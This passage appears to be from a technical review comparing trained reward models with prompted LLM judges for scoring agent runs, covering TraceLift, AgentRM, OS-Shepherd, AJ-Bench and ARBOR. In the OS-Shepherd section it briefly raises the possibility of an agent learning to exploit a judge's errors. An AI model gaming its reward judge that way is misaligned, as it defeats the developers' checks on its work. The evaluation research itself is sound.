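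The untrained ranker's advantages are mostly practical. It needs no labels, it can handle any task that someone can describe in a prompt, and developers can upgrade it by sending the same prompt to a better model. In OSReward, Claude Opus 4.8 judged much more accurately than GPT-4o with the same prompt. But a trained reward model can be much smaller, so each verdict costs less, and its training can target differences between candidates that a general model overlooks.

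### When nearly every sample gets full marks

*Correct Is Not Enough* compares the two directly, though on programming problems and not on agents that use tools. Its method, TraceLift, trains a planner, a model that writes out the reasoning for a solution. A second model with fixed weights, the executor, turns the reasoning into a program, and software tests check the program. The planner's reward is

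R = 0.5·V + 0.5·s·u

Here V is the test result, s is a score from 0 to 1 for the quality of the reasoning, and u is the executor's success rate with the reasoning minus its success rate without it.

In one version, s came from a reward model that the researchers had trained on groups of texts. Each group covered one problem and contained one good piece of reasoning and several copies with deliberate errors. In another version, s came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which the researchers prompted with the same rubric but did not train further. It gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged samples (95.5%).

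| Reward for the planner | Problems solved (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.49 |
| Tests only | 52.28 |
| Tests, plus trained reward model × u | 54.89 |
| Tests, plus prompted judge × u | 51.54 |
| Tests, plus trained reward model without u | 51.55 |

The prompted judge seems to have neither helped nor harmed training. Because s was almost always 1, the reward was close to 0.5V + 0.5u. The executor's success rate without the reasoning is the same for every sample on a problem, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the group mean. The two remaining terms both estimate how often the executor's programs pass the tests, which is roughly the signal that the tests alone provide. Of the 1,228 problems, the planner trained with the prompted judge solved nine fewer than the one trained on tests alone, which chance could easily explain, and 41 fewer than the one trained with the reward model, which is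 a more convincing difference.

The last row shows that the trained reward model did no better than the prompted judge when the researchers left out u. A version of the trained model for mathematics ranked the good reasoning above a flawed copy in 99.15% of held-out pairs, but those copies had the same seven kinds of error as its training data. The training labels came from a prompted judge that saw the correct answer or program, so some of the trained model's advantage may come from that extra information.

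Results from a judge with seven billion parameters can show that a sensible rubric isn't enough to make a model distinguish good outputs from bad ones, but not that a stronger judge would fail in the same way. In *Mid-Harness*, an untrained model with nine billion parameters failed to pick out better actions that GPT-5.6 Sol found. Strong judges can also bunch their scores. In OSReward, even the strongest gave nearly every successful run the top grade for alignment. Developers can check for bunching before training by looking at the spread of scores on a few hundred samples.

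### Does a reward model carry over to other tasks?

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) had a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters and no task-specific training choose the best of five complete trajectories. They didn't have it score each trajectory separately because it could then give all of them full marks. They compared its choices with those of a reward model they had trained on online shopping and on text simulations of household chores and science experiments.

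To collect training data, they let an agent try several actions from the same point and continue from each. They estimated the value of each point from the final scores of the runs that passed through it. Nobody had to grade individual steps, but the method needed an environment that scores each finished run, which a search agent answering open-ended questions doesn't have.

Across nine tasks, the agent averaged 52.7 with a single run in which it always took the most probable next word. Choosing the best of five sampled runs gave 61.5 with the trained reward model and 52.1 with the untrained judge. The judge's choices may still have had some value, because the five runs were sampled randomly and may have been worse on average than the single run. A random pick from the same five would have been a better baseline. But the trained model's result shows that better runs were usually available.

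Xia and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each of the three tasks. Each model mostly helped on the other tasks as well, whereas fine-tuning the agent itself on one task made it worse at the others. The reward model trained on all three tasks did better than the single-task models in most of the nine comparisons.

The combined reward model beat the single run on five of the six tasks outside its training data. The gain was large on BabyAI, a simulation that resembles the household task (from 52.1 to 70.6), but the score fell from 37.7 to 33.3 on a set of planning games. On ToolQuery, where the agent looks up information with software tools, the untrained judge scored slightly higher than the trained model, 83.1 against 82.1. With 60 test cases this is a tie, but ToolQuery is probably the closest of the nine tasks to a search agent's work. Given pairs of unfinished ToolQuery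 runs, the untrained judge also chose the one that had made more progress 81.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the trained model.

The reward model also worked with other agents. Xia and colleagues had trained it only on runs by an agent with eight billion parameters, yet it raised the average score of a 70-billion-parameter agent from 62.4 to 74.9. This is somewhat reassuring for cases where an evaluator has to judge a policy stronger than the one it was built for. But Xia and colleagues used the reward model only to select runs at test time, so neither agent could learn its weaknesses.

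### A cheap judge trained on other judges' verdicts

Sun and colleagues took their labels from prompted judges, so they didn't need an environment that scores runs. The judges were strong models that gave 321,631 verdicts on recorded computer-use runs, and the team kept the runs on which the verdicts were nearly unanimous. They then fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 billion and 35 billion parameters, to reproduce the verdicts and the reasoning behind them. Finally, they trained the models briefly with reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly failures that looked like successes. They call the resulting judges OS-Shepherd.

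The table compares the smaller trained model with untrained judges on OSReward. The last column gives the purity of the runs each judge would select from an agent that succeeds 30% of the time.

| Judge | Cost of judging all 1,019 runs ($) | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy, hard subset (%) | Failure recall (%) | Purity at p = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.04 | 89.7 | 69.7 | 88.9 | 78 |
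| GPT-5.5 | 45.44 | 89.5 | 67.3 | 87.8 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.17 | 86.1 | 56.3 | 80.2 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.02 | 87.0 | 57.0 | 79.8 | 67 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 1.36 | 86.1 | 60.2 | 86.0 | 73 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 1.36 | 76.7 | 39.4 | 59.9 | 51 |

Training made the model much less lenient. Its failure recall rose by 26 points, while its success recall fell from 98.9% to 86.6%. The larger 35-billion-parameter version reached about the same accuracy, with 85.6% overall and 62.7% on the hard subset.

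Sun and colleagues estimate the cost of judging a modest reinforcement learning run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task. The 51,200 verdicts would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Opus 4.8. OS-Shepherd is much cheaper than the best judges, but Gemini 3 Flash would cost only about $100 and is slightly more accurate overall than OS-Shepherd. Compared with cheap untrained judges, OS-Shepherd's main advantage is that it accepts fewer failed attempts, since the price difference is small.

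The improvement also appeared on benchmarks from other teams. On OSWorld and AndroidWorld, OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than any general Qwen judge, including one about 44 times its size. Sun and colleagues tested it only as a judge, so it is unclear whether an agent trained on its verdicts would learn to exploit its errors.

A more basic limitation is that OS-Shepherd can learn the errors in its labels. If all the prompted judges wrongly pass a failed run, it enters the training data as a unanimous success, and OS-Shepherd learns to accept runs like it. The clearest sign of inherited errors is in the grading of successful runs. About 61% of the training samples also contained the judges' grades for alignment and efficiency, and prompted judges were generally weak at this grading. OS-Shepherd-9B's grades were no better than giving every run the same grade, with a macro-recall of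 49.0% against a baseline of 50%. Its AUC for ranking better runs above worse ones was 58.5%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-5.5, so the strong untrained judge was better for choosing among several successful candidates.

### Voting and filtering by agreement

Combining judges by majority vote needs no training, but it gained only about one point in OSReward because the judges share so many errors. Cohen's κ between the top judges was about 0.71. For two judges that are each right 89.5% of the time, this implies that both are wrong on about 3% of runs, three times as many as if their errors were independent. When one judge is wrong, the other is also wrong about a third of the time. Using models from different companies hardly helps, because κ averaged 0.73 for judges from the same model family and 0.71 for those from different families.

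The filter behind OS-Shepherd's training data can discard runs on which the judges disagree, whereas a vote has to return a verdict on every run, even when the judges split two to one. Suppose three judges are each right on 90% of runs. In one case, their errors are independent. In the other, all three misjudge the same 8% of runs, and only their remaining errors are independent.

| | Independent errors (%) | Mostly shared errors (%) |
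|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts from one judge | 10 | 10 |
| Wrong verdicts from a majority vote | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| Runs left after requiring unanimity | 73 | 94 |
| Wrong verdicts among those runs | 0.1 | 8.5 |

The filter is extremely effective when the judges' errors are independent, but slightly worse than the vote when the errors are mostly shared. In that case, nearly all the runs it removes are ones that a single judge got wrong and the other two would have outvoted. Real judges' errors are somewhere between these two cases. Hardly any OSReward run fooled all the judges, but a filter built from only three or four strong judges has less variety among them.

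Sun and colleagues' filter removed the runs that divided the judges, about 15% of the total. A model trained without them gets little practice at the cases where a good judge is most needed. This may partly explain why OS-Shepherd-9B trails Opus 4.8 by 9.5 points on the hard subset but only 3.6 overall, although its size could also explain that. The reinforcement learning stage brought back some difficult runs, but mainly those that the fine-tuned model already judged correctly in some of its samples.

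Developers could use the same filter to choose an agent's training runs. It suits off-policy selection well, since recorded runs can go unused. But the agent would then lose hard cases too and train mostly on tasks whose results are easy to judge. An equivalent filter for a ranker would keep a choice only if several models, each reading the candidates in a different order, all choose the same one. That would remove much of the noise from position effects, but it wouldn't remove a preference for long answers that all the models share.

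### Judges that check for themselves

Adding more judges can't help when the record they read lacks the evidence they need. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives judges tools to look for missing evidence. For tasks on files, databases and office software, a program replays the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, and the judge inspects it, for example by reading a file or querying a table. For search tasks, the judge opens web pages and checks the agent's claims against them. The benchmark contains 516 trajectories on 155 tasks, and the judges assess one trajectory at a time.

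Shi and colleagues report F1 averaged over seven groups of tasks. The table adds J, calculated from their published error rates as the acceptance rate for good work minus the acceptance rate for bad work.

| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools | J without tools | J with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0 | 72.4 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 | 0.29 | 0.50 |

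F1 gives no credit for correctly rejecting a failure, so a judge that accepted everything would average about 67 on this benchmark, more than either model scored without tools. J would be zero for such a judge. With tools, J roughly doubled for both models, so the tools clearly helped. DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools also overtook Gemini 3 Pro, the best judge without tools, which scored 75.1.

Much of DeepSeek's gain came from recognising more successes rather than rejecting more failures. On the file tasks, its success recall rose from 70% to 91%, but it still accepted 49% of the failures, almost the same share as before. On the larger set of search tasks, its success recall rose from 51% to 83%, but its false positive rate also rose, from 21% to 36%. Its precision there stayed at about 82%, so a developer using it to select training examples would get many more good ones, but about the same proportion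 of bad ones. On the spreadsheet tasks, by contrast, tools cut GPT-5-mini's false positive rate from 37% to 9%.

When the judge had tools, most of its remaining mistakes came from how it interpreted the evidence. On the same search tasks, DeepSeek misread what a tool returned in about 40% of its errors and drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence in about 54%. In one file task, the agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in the original folder. The judge found every leftover copy and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but it accepted the run because the agent's interpretation was "defensible and consistent". More reasoning didn't reliably help. GPT-5-mini's F1 rose from 72.4 at low effort to 76.0 at medium, then fell to 73.8 at high.

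Shi and colleagues describe this kind of judging as substantially more expensive, and every office-software trajectory needed its own cloud machine. They also excluded search tasks whose answers change quickly, because the judge might see different web content from what the agent saw. On the Betts question, a judge with a browser could open the Britannica page and confirm that Glenn's orbit was in 1962. It would have to run both searches to compare the two candidate queries at step 3, and off-policy ranking would then lose much of its cost advantage.

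### Criteria that earn their place

A developer can also check the criteria themselves. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, did this while training search agents with GRPO, eight runs per question. The main reward was the overlap between the agent's answer and a reference answer. A second, smaller reward came from criteria about the search process, which the system wrote and tested as training went on:

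1. For a question with both better and worse answers, a prompted model, Qwen3-Plus, compares the runs and drafts criteria that might explain the difference.
2. The system tries each draft on the same runs. It keeps the draft only if the resulting scores differ between runs and don't favour the worse answers.
3. Once eight drafts have accumulated, Qwen3-Plus merges them into general criteria that apply to any question.
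4. For later questions, Qwen3-Plus compares pairs of runs on two of these criteria, in random order. To save calls, it compares only some of the pairs.
5. The system drops a criterion that stops separating the runs or starts to favour worse answers.

The most used criterion, applied to 101 groups of runs, was to identify the right person or thing by its standard name before searching for facts about it. Another was to stop searching only when the evidence is sufficient, which a ranker might miss if its prompt asks for minimal steps.

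The table gives average accuracy on four sets of multi-step questions, in per cent. The last two columns are variants without reusable criteria.

| Agent size (parameters) | Answer reward only | Reusable criteria | Criteria used once, then discarded | Fixed checklist for each question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 55.6 | 59.6 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| 8 billion | 56.9 | 61.1 | 58.5 | 56.9 |
| 14 billion | 60.8 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 56.7 |

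Reusable criteria gave the best results at every agent size. The fixed checklists, which a model wrote from the question and reference answer without seeing any runs, lowered the largest agent's accuracy by 4.1 points compared with the answer reward alone. Qwen3-Plus both supplied the process rewards and graded the final answers, which could have inflated the gains, but the gains were nearly the same when an independent model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the answers (3.6, 4.0 and 1.9 points). Measured by exact match, the gains were smaller (1.5 to 2.0 points). The averages cover five evaluations of each agent rather than repeated training runs, so the consistency across three sizes is better evidence than any single difference.

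Part of the benefit probably comes from the 41% to 48% of groups in which every run got the same answer reward, since that reward alone would give GRPO no training signal there. The criteria separated the runs in 32% to 42% of these groups, depending on the agent, and in more than half of the groups where every answer was wrong.

When every trajectory in a group is wrong, the prompted judge's score alone determines which failure is reinforced. Liu and colleagues multiply this process score by 0.1 to limit its influence, but if GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, the division cancels the scaling. The agents still improved. Rewarding the best failure may be fairly safe when the judge uses criteria that have already favored correct answers on other questions.

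Unlike a purely zero-shot ranker, ARBOR therefore needs reference answers. It uses them to test the criteria, not to make the pairwise comparisons. A developer with a few hundred answered questions could test criteria on those, then add the ones that pass to the prompt of a ranker for open-ended questions. Liu and colleagues didn't try this, and criteria that work for short factual answers might not suit long ones.
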